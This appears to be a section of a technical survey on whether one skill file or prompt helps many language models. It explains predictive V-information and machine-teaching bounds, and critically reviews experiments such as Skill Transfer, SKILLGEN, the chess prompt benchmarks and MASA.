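Shannon's measure gives encrypted A and plain A the same 0.53 bits, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure, *predictive V-information*, that gives them different values.

V is a *predictive family*, the set of prediction rules that a receiver can use. Each rule f takes either an input x or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability for each possible answer. A rule's penalty on a question is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer y, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The definition has three steps.

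1. Find the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve without the input: H_V(Y | ∅) = min over f of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y).
2. Find the lowest average penalty with the input: H_V(Y | X) = min over f of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).
3. Subtract: I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

(Strictly, "min" should be the infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) Without a hint, the best prediction is even odds, with a penalty of 1 bit. A receiver who can read A does best by assigning 90% probability to its answer, which lowers the average penalty to 0.47 bits. A therefore contains 0.53 usable bits for that receiver. If no rule in V can decrypt A, even odds remain the best prediction and A contains no usable bits for the receiver limited to V. B contains 0.12 usable bits for both receivers.

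Xu and colleagues also require *optional ignorance*. If a rule in V can produce some set of probabilities, V must also contain a rule that produces the same probabilities whatever the input is. A neural network can usually do this by setting some weights to zero. The best penalty with the input is then never worse than the best penalty without it, so V-information is never negative. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist* that estimates from finite data can still fall slightly below zero, and they use a threshold of 0.01 bits when testing whether an input contains anything usable.

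If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any smaller family, the amount depends on which rules it contains. Enlarging a family never raises either penalty, but the difference between them may go up or down, because a larger family may also predict better without the input. The ranking of two inputs can also reverse between receivers, even when one receiver can do everything the other can. For example, adding decryption to the second receiver's family makes hint A more useful to it than hint B, where B was more useful before.

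Processing X can also increase its V-information about Y, even though the *data processing inequality* rules out any increase in their Shannon mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information, but it lets a person or a language model predict things from the message that they couldn't before.

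This matters a good deal for guidance. The answer to a well-posed maths problem follows from the problem, so a hint adds no Shannon information for someone who has already read the problem. What it can do is some of the receiver's work. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended V-information to cover what an input adds to something the receiver already has:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

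If B is the task and X is the guidance, this quantity is the theory's closest equivalent to a gain. When a receiver can already solve the problem with certainty, H_V(Y | B) is zero and no hint can help it. Guidance of this kind is useful only because receivers have limits, which favours the relational view.

Models can share the same limits, so a quantity defined relative to a model may still vary little among the models people use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) scored how easy individual examples were for several language models. The scores correlated above 0.80 between models on a large set of inference questions, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on a set of grammaticality judgements. These scores were for test questions rather than guidance, so they show only that scores can agree across models and that the agreement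 varies with the material.

Texts can also gain usable information for models with little or no gain for people. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million product listings on Etsy. They had one model decide whether to select each product, then trained copies of another model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. After ChatGPT's release, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A separate study with people found little or no change in human-usable information. Because the bits measure information about what an AI agent will decide rather than what is true, the listings may have become more effective at steering agents without becoming more useful to them.

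### When a good hint does harm

Ethayarajh and colleagues also introduced a version for single cases, *pointwise V-information*:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the best rule without the input and g′ is the best rule with it. When hint A is right, its PVI for someone who can read it is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about +0.85 bits. When A is wrong, it is 1 + log₂ 0.1, or about −2.32 bits. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives back the 0.53 bits.

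Pointwise values can be negative because the receiver must use one rule for all cases. That rule can ignore A altogether, but it can't ignore A only when A is wrong, because the receiver has no way to identify those cases. In one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' examples, the sentence "Wash you!", which the grammar dataset labels as unacceptable, scored −4.6 bits. With the sentence as input, the model gave the correct label about a twenty-fourth of the probability it gave without it.

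So a hint that makes a receiver fail one particular task may still be good for a perfect user. But neither Blackwell's ideal receiver nor a predictive family with optional ignorance can do worse with a hint, by its own measure of loss, when averaged over many tasks of the kind the hint was meant for. If a receiver does worse on average in a test and the result isn't noise, the receiver must have departed from the assumptions.

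### How a prompted model departs from the assumptions

Language models depart from them in several ways. V-information uses the best rule in a family, and researchers normally look for it by training one copy of a model with the input and another without. Neural networks meet the definition of a predictive family, Ethayarajh and colleagues write, "provided they are finetuned without any frozen parameters". In a skill test, all of the receiver's parameters are frozen. The model is a single rule f, and the family that contains only f fails optional ignorance unless f happens to ignore its input. One can still calculate the average of

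log₂ f[x](y) − log₂ f[∅](y)

but nothing keeps it above zero. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the pointwise measure to prompting, but that doesn't restore the guarantee. A developer can add "disregard this advice if it doesn't help", and whether the model then does so is a question for an experiment.

A developer who controls the prompt can restore part of the guarantee by testing a skill on the model and leaving it out if it does harm. The developer and model, taken as one system, have then ignored the skill. This protects against skills that do harm on average, but not against harm in individual cases, and it requires a separate test for each model.

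The ideal receiver also knows that A is right 90% of the time, whereas a model that finds a hint in its prompt has to guess how far to trust it. The obedient expert in the table lost 5 points because it trusted A too much. Frey and Ethayarajh note that even when researchers train the receiver, they have no guarantee of finding the best rule for a large model.

Skill files raise a more basic difficulty. Blackwell's experiments and V-information both concern inputs that vary with the unknown state, as A and B do from one question to the next, but a skill file is the same text for every task in a test. An input that never changes is statistically independent of the answers, and Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is exactly zero under independence. Yet the measured gains from skills are not all zero. There are at least two possible ways to reconcile these facts. A file of facts about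 a codebase can be treated as evidence about something that varies between projects, such as which library a project uses. A file of general working habits can be treated as a setting that switches the model from one rule to another. Its usefulness then depends on which rule the model was following before, which leaves much less room for usefulness to be a property of the text alone.

Gains are usually measured in points and V-information in bits, and the two don't always change together. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their models for too long, V-information fell to its lowest level while accuracy was only slightly below its peak, because the probability the models gave to correct answers dropped well before they started giving wrong ones.

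### One lesson for several learners

Theorists of *machine teaching* have asked whether one set of training examples can serve several learners. These learners update on examples rather than reading advice, but the teacher faces much the same problem as someone who has to publish one skill for all models.

For a single learner, the *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest training set from which it learns the target exactly. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, show how this breaks down with two. Their learners estimate the slope of a line by ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero. A number λ sets the strength of the pull, and the estimate is

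Σxy / (λ + Σx²)

If the true slope is 1, a learner with λ = 1 estimates it exactly from the single example x = 1, y = 2, and a learner with λ = 3 does so from x = 1, y = 4. If the examples are swapped, the first learner estimates 2 and the second estimates 0.5. Each learner does better with its own example, so the ranking of the two examples reverses from one learner to the other. With the wrong example, the first learner's error is 1, the same as before any teaching, when its estimate was 0. No finite set of examples can teach both learners exactly, because Σxy would have to equal both 1 + Σx² and 3 + Σx².

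Zhu and colleagues therefore allow some error. The *class teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest training set that brings every learner's squared error down to ε or less, so it is set by the learner that does worst. For ridge learners with values of λ between λ_L and λ_U, a true slope θ whose square exceeds ε, and values of x no larger than 1 in size, it is

n = (λ_U − λ_L) |θ| / (2√ε) − (λ_L + λ_U) / 2

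rounded up, with a minimum of one example. To bring the two learners above within 0.1 of the true slope, ε is 0.01 and n is 10 − 2 = 8. Eight examples with x = 1 and y values that add up to 9.9 leave the first learner at 1.1 and the second at 0.9.

In this model, the number of examples needed depends on the spread between the most extreme learners, and the number of learners doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand learners with λ between 1 and 3 need the same eight examples, and adding one at λ = 10 raises the requirement to 40. Splitting the class can reduce the total. If the learners fill the whole range from 1 to 3, four sections with one example each are enough, half the total for a single class. A separate lesson for each learner would use more examples than necessary, since similar learners can share.

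Zhu and colleagues aim for the worst learner, but a teacher could aim for the average one instead. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes both versions. In *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018) studied learners with different starting points and learning rates. A teacher who knows exactly how they learn can bring all N of them within ε of the target with on the order of min(d, N) × log(1/ε) shared examples, where d is the number of dimensions in the problem. Here extra learners do raise the bound, until there are as many learners as dimensions.

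Prerequisites can make a shared lesson much less efficient. In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, Taşkesen (2026) models learners who can take in a lesson only if they already have the concepts it builds on. Otherwise the lesson conveys nothing to them, however it is phrased. In one example, two learners both start from counting and end at multiplication, but one must learn addition before it can understand rows and columns, and the other must learn rows and columns before addition. At the start, only the first can use a lesson on addition, and only the second can use a lesson on rows and columns. Neither learner is stronger, so ranking them by ability couldn't predict which lesson would help which learner.

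Taşkesen proves that if one learner has all of another's concepts and the two otherwise learn in the same way, the same lesson is at least as informative to the first learner, in Blackwell's sense. When learners are of different types, a common curriculum can be slower than individual teaching by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types. Learners in this setting never lose a concept, so material meant for someone else only takes up their time. A prompted model can also do worse by following such material, and Taşkesen's bounds don't account for that harm.

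## Guidance that helps every receiver tested

The theory does not rule out a text that helps every model people use, and a few experiments have produced texts that come close. Most of these experiments do not show whether another text would have helped more.

In the most striking case, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, rewrote a spreadsheet skill separately for two weak models. Both new versions also raised a stronger model's score, and by more than the original skill had.

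### How Skill Transfer rewrites a skill

Lan and colleagues suspected that a strong model quietly fills in steps that a skill leaves out, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it and checking it afterwards. A weak model with the same skill skips those steps and fails. Their method finds the missing steps and writes them into the skill, without retraining either model. (MASA, another method for fitting skills to models, works from a written profile of the target model instead.)

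The strong model, gpt-5.4 in the main experiments, first attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, with up to five tries at each. The method keeps only the tasks that the strong model solves. The weak model then attempts the same tasks in the same harness. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, the full record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results.

Raw trajectories are hard to compare because two models can do the same thing in different words and with different code. A language model therefore turns each pair of trajectories into two short lists of steps. Every step gets one of six general labels (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a more specific tag, such as one for writing or repairing a formula. Each step also includes the code and output that show what the agent did. The labelling model reads both trajectories together because it might otherwise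 tag the same step differently in each.

The method then lines up the two lists in order and adds up the differences:

- A pair of steps with the same label and the same tag costs 0.
- A pair with the same label but different tags costs 0.5.
- A pair with the same tag but different labels costs 0.75.
- A pair that differs in both costs 1, and so does any step without a partner.

The smallest possible total is the *graph edit distance*. Dividing it by the combined number of steps in both lists gives a figure between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, two lists of five steps each have a distance of 4, or 0.40 after the division.

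This figure measures how much the procedures differ but not where, so a second model, the diagnoser, looks for five kinds of gap: a step the weak model leaves out, a step it does less thoroughly, a failed step with no counterpart in the strong model's run, steps in a different order, and a skill it should have loaded but didn't. The diagnoser has to quote the code or output behind each gap. It then groups similar gaps across tasks and passes on those that appear in at least one failed task or at least two successful ones. Gaps in successful tasks count because they may cause failures elsewhere.

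Finally, a third model, the patcher, edits the skill. It adds missing steps as compulsory ones and makes vague steps more precise. The weak model tries the training tasks again with the edited skill, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. Lan and colleagues keep whichever version, including the original, gives the weak model the highest pass rate on 30 separate validation tasks.

One case shows why a single round may not be enough. An early patch got gpt-4.1-mini to recalculate workbooks after editing them, but in seven failed tasks it still stopped after a superficial check. In one it only confirmed that the file existed, and in another it read the row below the one it should have checked. The diagnoser's next, much more specific proposal required the agent to reopen the saved file twice, once for the formulas and once for the values, and to check the cells named in the request, the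 first and last edited rows, a row in between, and something that should not have changed.

### What the stronger model gained

Lan and colleagues ran the spreadsheet tests on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real requests from online forums, and started from Anthropic's official xlsx skill. The table shows the percentage of 200 test tasks that each model solved.

| Receiver | Alone | Original skill | Rewritten for gpt-4.1-mini | Rewritten for gpt-5.4-mini |
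|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | not tested |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | not tested | 51.5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 76.5 | 81.3 |

The original skill helped the weakest and strongest models but lowered the middle model's score by 8.5 points. Lan and colleagues tested eight combinations of a weak model and a benchmark, using two model families. In six of them, the weak model scored lower with the original skill than with no skill. The same skill raised the strong model's score on every benchmark.

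With the rewritten skills, the weak models beat their unaided scores in all eight combinations, though some margins were tiny. On OfficeQA, which asks for figures from old US Treasury bulletins, gpt-4.1-mini rose from 17.1% to 18.6%, a gain of one question out of 70.

In the spreadsheet table, each rewritten skill beats the original for both models that tried it, but one of the two is always the model for which Lan and colleagues rewrote the skill. The result for gpt-5.4 with the skill rewritten for gpt-4.1-mini is more informative, because nobody had adjusted that text to gpt-5.4's failures. The skill added 17.5 points to gpt-5.4's unaided score, about twice what the original added. According to Anthropic's guide, detail meant for a small model may be too much for a large one, but the extra detail apparently did gpt-5.4 no harm overall.

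In the same table, gpt-5.4 did better with the original skill than with no skill, while gpt-5.4-mini did worse, so the order reverses if "no skill" counts as an option. These results support the claim that some texts are better than others for every receiver tested, but they count against a single ranking of all the options that holds for every receiver.

Lan and colleagues didn't swap the two rewritten skills between the weak models, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, so we don't know whether one skill is better for every model. gpt-5.4 did better with the skill for gpt-5.4-mini than with the one for gpt-4.1-mini. If gpt-4.1-mini does better with its own skill, then which skill is better depends on the model using it, but if it doesn't, the skill for gpt-5.4-mini might be better for all three.

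They also didn't run the procedure on gpt-5.4's own failures, which might have produced a skill that took gpt-5.4 past 81.3%. The experiment therefore shows only that a text written for a weak model can beat a skill that nobody had adjusted to the benchmark, not that it is the best text for a strong model.

The 81.3% is a little odd, because a single run of 200 tasks can give 81.0% or 81.5% but not 81.3%, and all the other pass rates on this benchmark are multiples of 0.5. It could be an average of three runs, since 488 successes in 600 attempts is 81.33%, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs. It could also be a mistake, because 81.3% is gpt-5.4-mini's score with the original skill on DABench, a data-analysis benchmark with 150 test tasks. Little depends on this figure, since the other rewritten skill took gpt-5.4 to 76.5%, 18 tasks more than it solved with the original.

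### Why would a strong model need the missing steps?

Lan and colleagues argue that writing down the steps the original skill leaves out helps even gpt-5.4, because it doesn't supply them every time on its own. An explicit step helps both a weak model that would always skip it and a stronger model that performs it inconsistently.

The method makes this plausible. gpt-5.4 had up to five tries at each training task, and only its successes served as examples, so the rewritten skill describes what gpt-5.4 does on a good run. On the test tasks, gpt-5.4 may have been following a record of its own best behaviour. But the paper gives only pass rates for gpt-5.4 with the rewritten skills, not how often it performed each step, so readers can't check the explanation directly.

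Some evidence also suggests that imitating the strong model's procedure is not enough. With the original skill, gpt-5.4-mini's steps moved much closer to those of gpt-5.4, with the normalised distance falling from 0.227 to 0.111, yet the model's score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. With the rewritten skill, the distance was only slightly smaller, at 0.095, but the score was 12 points higher than with the original skill. What the model did within each step must have mattered a good deal.

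The edits suggest other explanations. Lan and colleagues print the changes made for gpt-5.4-mini, which removed 63 lines and added 79, many of them very long. The original skill required the agent always to use Excel formulas and never to paste in values it had calculated in Python. The new version allows fixed values when the request calls for them. The patcher was correcting a rule that was wrong for some tasks, which could help a model of any strength.

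Other additions are quite narrow, such as advice on averaging the latest few non-blank entries in a row or adding up codes that mix a letter with a number. They presumably come from failures on the training tasks, which belong to the same benchmark as the test tasks, so gpt-5.4 may have gained partly from advice on the kinds of problem that SpreadsheetBench contains. The obvious control would be to give gpt-5.4 a skill from EvoSkill, a rival method that revises a skill using only the weak model's failures. With EvoSkill's skills, gpt-4.1-mini scored 36.5% and gpt-5.4-mini scored 50.0%, but Lan and colleagues don't report a score for gpt-5.4.

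A test on another benchmark, WikiTableQuestions, suggests that not all of the advice is so specific. The benchmark consists of questions about tables, and in this version the agent writes its answer into a spreadsheet cell. On 250 questions, gpt-4.1-mini scored 44.4% with the original skill and 69.2% with the rewritten one. gpt-5.4-mini gained only five questions, rising from 75.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues didn't include gpt-5.4 in this test.

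These results lend support to Phoenix's recommendation to test skills on weaker models to expose gaps, since failures by weak models led to changes that helped a strong one. Without guidance, the models' scores range widely, from 15.5% to 59.0%, but there are only three models, all from OpenAI. One of them, gpt-5.4, also diagnosed the failures and wrote the patches, so it received text that it had written itself. Lan and colleagues add that explicit steps can't do much for a model that lacks the underlying ability.

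### A chess prompt that helped seven other models

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They tuned prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and tested them on another 559. A model sees the position and the legal moves, and it solves a puzzle only if it finds every move in the reference solution.

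Six optimisers, programs that search for better prompts, all began with the same one-line instruction to find the single best move. Some added worked examples, some rewrote the instruction, and some did both. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed new wording where an optimiser needed it. Lesort and colleagues then gave each model's best prompt, unchanged, to the seven other models. They had no prompt to transfer from GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best one was the original instruction. That left seven prompts, each tested on seven new receivers, for 49 pairs. Compared with the original instruction, the average score rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

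One of the seven prompts raised the average score of every other model. The optimiser had tuned it for Jev 1.13, which picks a move from the list instead of generating text and solved only 7.27% of the puzzles with the original instruction. The other models gained between 0.18 and 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, going from 14.49% to 17.59%, which is higher than the 16.28% it averaged with prompts that the most successful optimiser tuned for DeepSeek itself.

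Jev's prompt still wasn't the best for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.57 points on average from prompts that one optimiser had tuned for it, and at most 3.10 from Jev's. But Flash Lite's best prompt made five of the seven other models worse than they were with the original instruction. All five did better with Jev's prompt, while Flash Lite did better with its own, so the ranking of the two prompts depends on the model. Like the skill that Huang and colleagues gave to six receivers, Jev's prompt is evidence that one text can help every model in a group, and also evidence against a single ranking of texts.

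The finding that Jev's prompt helped every model depends on its smallest gains. A gain of 0.18 points is one puzzle in 559, averaged over three runs, and most of these models' scores with an unchanged prompt varied by more than that from run to run. Lesort and colleagues also tested seven prompts, any of which could have helped every other model. If each of the 49 results had an independent 31-in-49 chance of being positive, whatever the prompt, at least one of the seven prompts would help all seven other models about a quarter of the time. This calculation is crude, but it means that helping all seven isn't by itself strong evidence that Jev's prompt is special. DeepSeek's gain is more convincing because it is large compared with the variation between runs.

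If the prompt is more portable than the others, the way Jev answers may be part of the reason. The benchmark counts badly formatted or illegal moves as wrong, so a prompt can raise a text-generating model's score just by fixing its formatting. Jev can't make those mistakes, so a prompt that improves its score has to help it choose better moves, and that kind of advice might be useful to more models. By length, the prompts that worked best for Flash Lite were about 78% worked examples, and the rest was general chess advice. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested.

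The eight models came from several companies and scored from 5.84% to 31.90% with the original instruction. But the transfer test didn't include the strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 55.40%. A prompt that is harmless to the eight weaker models could still lower the score of a model that solves more than half of the puzzles.

### Harmless transfers and blank skills

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, tested for harm more directly. Their system writes a skill from a model's own successes and failures. It pairs each failure with the most similar success and looks for what the model did in one and not in the other. Then it runs the model on a set of verification tasks with and without the draft skill and counts two things: *repairs*, where the skill turns a failure into a success, and *regressions*, where it turns a success into a failure. On m tasks,

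gain = (repairs − regressions) / m

The system revises the skill for up to eight rounds and keeps the draft with the largest gain. It accepts that draft only if repairs outnumber regressions by at least two and by at least 5% of the number of verification tasks. Otherwise, the model gets a blank skill.

To test whether skills transfer between models, Ma and colleagues took the final skill from each of six models and gave it to the other five, on four benchmarks with 100 test tasks each. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all the skills, so they differ because of the runs they were written from, not because of the writer. Of the 120 transfers, 70% left the receiver no worse off and 42% raised its score by more than five points.

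The 70% is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the blank skills, which have a gain of exactly zero for every receiver and so always count as harmless transfers. Blank skills don't inflate the 42%, since they can't add five points.

The remaining 30% amounts to 36 harmful transfers. There were 24 skills, one for each combination of source model and benchmark, and each went to five receivers. Since a skill could harm at most five receivers, at least eight skills made some other model worse. Ma and colleagues had checked the skills only on the models that supplied the runs, and passing that check evidently didn't guarantee that a skill wouldn't harm other models.

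Verification didn't always guarantee safety for the source model either. On one set of household tasks in ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B's skill passed verification and then lowered the model's score on the 255 test tasks from 67.45% to 65.10%. The skill repaired 51 failures and broke 57 successes, so the outcome changed on 108 tasks even though the score fell by only about two points. In these studies, "harmless to every receiver" means harmless on average over the tasks, so guidance described this way can still break a user's particular task.

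The skills that helped receivers most on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B on ALFWorld and from GPT-5.4-Nano on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Neither source was among the strongest models. These averages don't show that either source's skill helped every receiver, but together with Jev's prompt they suggest that a model's own ability is a poor guide to how widely the text built from its runs will help.

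### Prompts that other models could still use

Sometimes the more basic question is whether another model can use a text at all. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt containing a 1,749-character example of how to turn requests for Python code into logical expressions, then shortened it as far as they could for each of six models.

The cutting procedure comes from software debugging. A program splits the example into pieces and tests whether one piece is enough by itself or can be left out. It keeps a cut only if the model still produces the expected logical expressions for two test inquiries, and does so again when the program repeats the inquiries. When no cut of that size works, the program tries smaller pieces, and it stops when it can remove nothing more. On average, the procedure removed 65.3% of the characters. It tended to remove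 prose explanations and more often kept identifiers and logical expressions.

Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each model's shortened example to the other five models. They ran the whole exercise at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 transfers produced output in a valid form, and those 22 matched the full prompt's results 78.1% of the time on average. The other five models could all use the version made for gemma-2-9b, with an average match of 96.7%, and the version made for Mistral-Small-24B, with an average match of 88.8%. None could use the version made for Qwen-2.5-32b.

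At temperature 0.5, four of the six shortened examples now worked with every other model, including the one for Qwen-2.5-32b, with an average match of 93.4%. The one for gemma-2-9b no longer did. Only Mistral-Small-24B had a shortened example that worked with every other model both times. But the program had repeated the cutting at each temperature and produced different texts, so knowing the source model does little to explain what made an example portable.

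Alfageeh and colleagues attribute most of the difference to length. The Qwen-2.5-32b version that no other model could use had about 63 tokens, while the later one had about 97. They think a model that still works after drastic cuts is relying on tendencies that other models don't share, and that a longer version keeps more of what the others need. This fits with Skill Transfer, where writing out the omitted steps helped more than one model. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest version at temperature 0, about 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, produced valid output from four of the five other models, although its average match was low.

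A perfect score means that the short prompt reproduces the results of the full one. It doesn't measure gain, because the study has no condition without examples. The prompts that every model could use are evidence that a text can stay useful across receivers, but not that it was the best text for any of them, since nobody tried to improve on the original. The models ranged from 8 to 72 billion parameters, but their unaided scores are unknown, so they don't form a ladder in the sense used for the other experiments. The tests also covered only two inquiries, each with two requests for code, which is very little material for a claim about universal prompts.

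Even so, shortening a prompt for a particular model didn't reliably produce the best short prompt for that model. At temperature 0, Qwen-2.5-72b matched the full prompt's results 90.8% of the time with the prompt shortened for it, and 100% of the time with prompts shortened for three smaller models, gemma-2-9b, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

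## Guidance whose ranking reverses between receivers

In other experiments, the best text for one model was among the worst for another. The researchers usually propose a cause, such as too much detail or rules that a strong model follows too literally. If some of these causes are right, good advice might still help every model, provided that each gets it in a suitable form.

### One set of principles at three levels of detail

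*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the principles of a skill library fixed and varied only its level of detail. The receivers were four Qwen3 models, which are open models from Alibaba, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They worked on the household tasks in ALFWorld, where an agent types commands such as "go to countertop 1". At each step, a small search model picked the most relevant skills from the library and added them to the prompt.

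The moderate version was an existing library from an earlier project, SkillRL. Yu and colleagues rewrote it as a concise version and a detailed one. For searching a room, the concise entry is one sentence about checking every surface and container once before returning to any. The moderate entry adds a rule to check unopened places first and a description of when the advice applies. The detailed entry has six numbered steps with exact commands, a worked example about finding a mug, and an instruction never to skip the search.

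The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first overall and then for each of ALFWorld's six task types. Pick2 tasks involve two objects.

| Model | Skills | Overall | Clean | Cool | Heat | Look | Pick | Pick2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 17.1 | 18.5 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| | Concise | 16.4 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| | Moderate | **20.0** | 29.6 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 8.3 |
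| | Detailed | 12.8 | 16.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 46.7 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | **32.1** | 29.6 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 20.8 |
| | Concise | 27.9 | 33.9 | 11.3 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 25.0 |
| | Moderate | 25.0 | 40.7 | 20.0 | 31.2 | 38.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| | Detailed | 17.1 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 37.9 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 43.8 | 38.5 | 65.7 | 29.2 |
| | Concise | 36.8 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 43.4 | 74.2 | 30.3 |
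| | Moderate | 42.1 | 44.4 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 68.6 | 33.3 |
| | Detailed | **47.5** | 46.4 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 36.4 | 44.4 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| | Concise | 40.7 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 37.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 33.9 |
| | Moderate | 41.4 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 20.8 |
| | Detailed | **42.9** | 46.4 | 36.4 | 31.2 | 60.0 | 54.8 | 28.6 |

Some of these rankings rest on small differences. Qwen3-4B did best with moderate detail, but that beat its score with no skills by only four tasks out of 140, and Qwen3-32B's scores with the three versions are only about two points apart.

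The ranking reverses much more clearly between the two middle models. Qwen3-8B scored 10.8 points higher with the concise version than with the detailed one, while Qwen3-14B scored 10.7 points higher with the detailed one. Compared with no guidance, the detailed version lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 15 points and raised Qwen3-14B's by 9.6. By contrast, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both gained from the detailed version and differed only in how much.

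The comparison has a small flaw. The percentages are consistent with 140 attempts for the runs with no skills and with moderate skills, but 280 attempts, with a slightly different mix of task types, for the runs with concise and detailed skills. Applying the same mix throughout changes no overall score by more than a point and doesn't change how the conditions rank for any model. The individual tasks may still have differed in difficulty, so the comparison between the concise and detailed versions is the safest.

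Yu and colleagues read through Qwen3-8B's runs to find out why skills hurt it. Without skills, the model often went straight into a short sequence of actions that worked, but with them it explored and deliberated more than it needed to. The results for individual task types fit this account fairly well. On Pick, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 54.3% without skills to 6.5% with the detailed version. On Heat, where it almost always failed without skills, all three versions helped.

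Contrary to Anthropic's warning about giving large models too much detail, the detailed version harmed the two Qwen3 models with the lowest unaided scores and helped the two with the highest. Yu and colleagues found no simple rule in either direction, and their second experiment, with three of Google's Gemma3 models, supports them:

| Model | None | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
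| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

Gemma3-12B had the lowest unaided score of the three models, but it gained 7.1 points from the detailed version. Gemma3-4B completed no tasks with that version. The zero score suggests that Gemma3-4B failed in some basic way, perhaps by no longer issuing valid commands, but Yu and colleagues don't explain it.

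Some rankings were the same for every tested model in a family. The concise version helped all three Gemma3 models and beat the moderate version for each of them. On Look tasks, all four Qwen3 models did best with the detailed version. However, each of those Look scores came from only 13 to 30 attempts, and the two smaller Gemma3 models did worse on Look tasks with the detailed version than with no skills.

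### Rewriting the library for each model

Yu and colleagues address these reversals with MASA, which rewrites the library separately for each receiver. A stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the receiver's failed attempts and a "model card" describing the receiver's design, training, strengths and weaknesses, then revises the skills.

The search has two stages. In the first, the teacher rewrites the general skills for up to ten rounds and keeps a new version only if it raises the receiver's average reward across all task types. The reward for one attempt is

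R = success − λ × (share of steps that changed nothing)

where success is 1 or 0 and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for stalling. In the second stage, the teacher holds the general skills fixed and searches separately for better skills for each task type. Instead of refining one draft, it grows a tree of alternatives and decides at each round whether to work on a promising draft or a neglected one.

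The table compares the receivers' scores with no library, with the shared library, and with the rewritten library. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Model | ALFWorld alone | Shared | Rewritten | WebShop alone | Shared | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 57.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 28.6 |
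| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 34.6 |

Every fixed version of the skills lowered Qwen3-8B's score on ALFWorld, but it gained 25.8 points from skills written for it. But when the teacher rewrote the library once, using the model card but no trial runs, Qwen3-8B scored 27.1%, still below its unaided score.

A plausible cause of the WebShop results is that the three larger models tended to write long passages of reasoning before acting and used up their allotted steps. Qwen3-14B wrote such passages at 97% of steps and Qwen3-4B at none. When Yu and colleagues replaced the searched general skills with ones the teacher had written in a single attempt, the larger models' scores fell by between 19 and 25 points, and Qwen3-4B's by 3. The searched general skills apparently corrected a fault that Qwen3-4B doesn't have. All four models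 still scored higher with the searched skills, so the ranking did not reverse and only the size of the gain differed.

On questions that require searching the web, even the shared library raised every model's average, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Rewriting added another 0.5 to 2.8 points.

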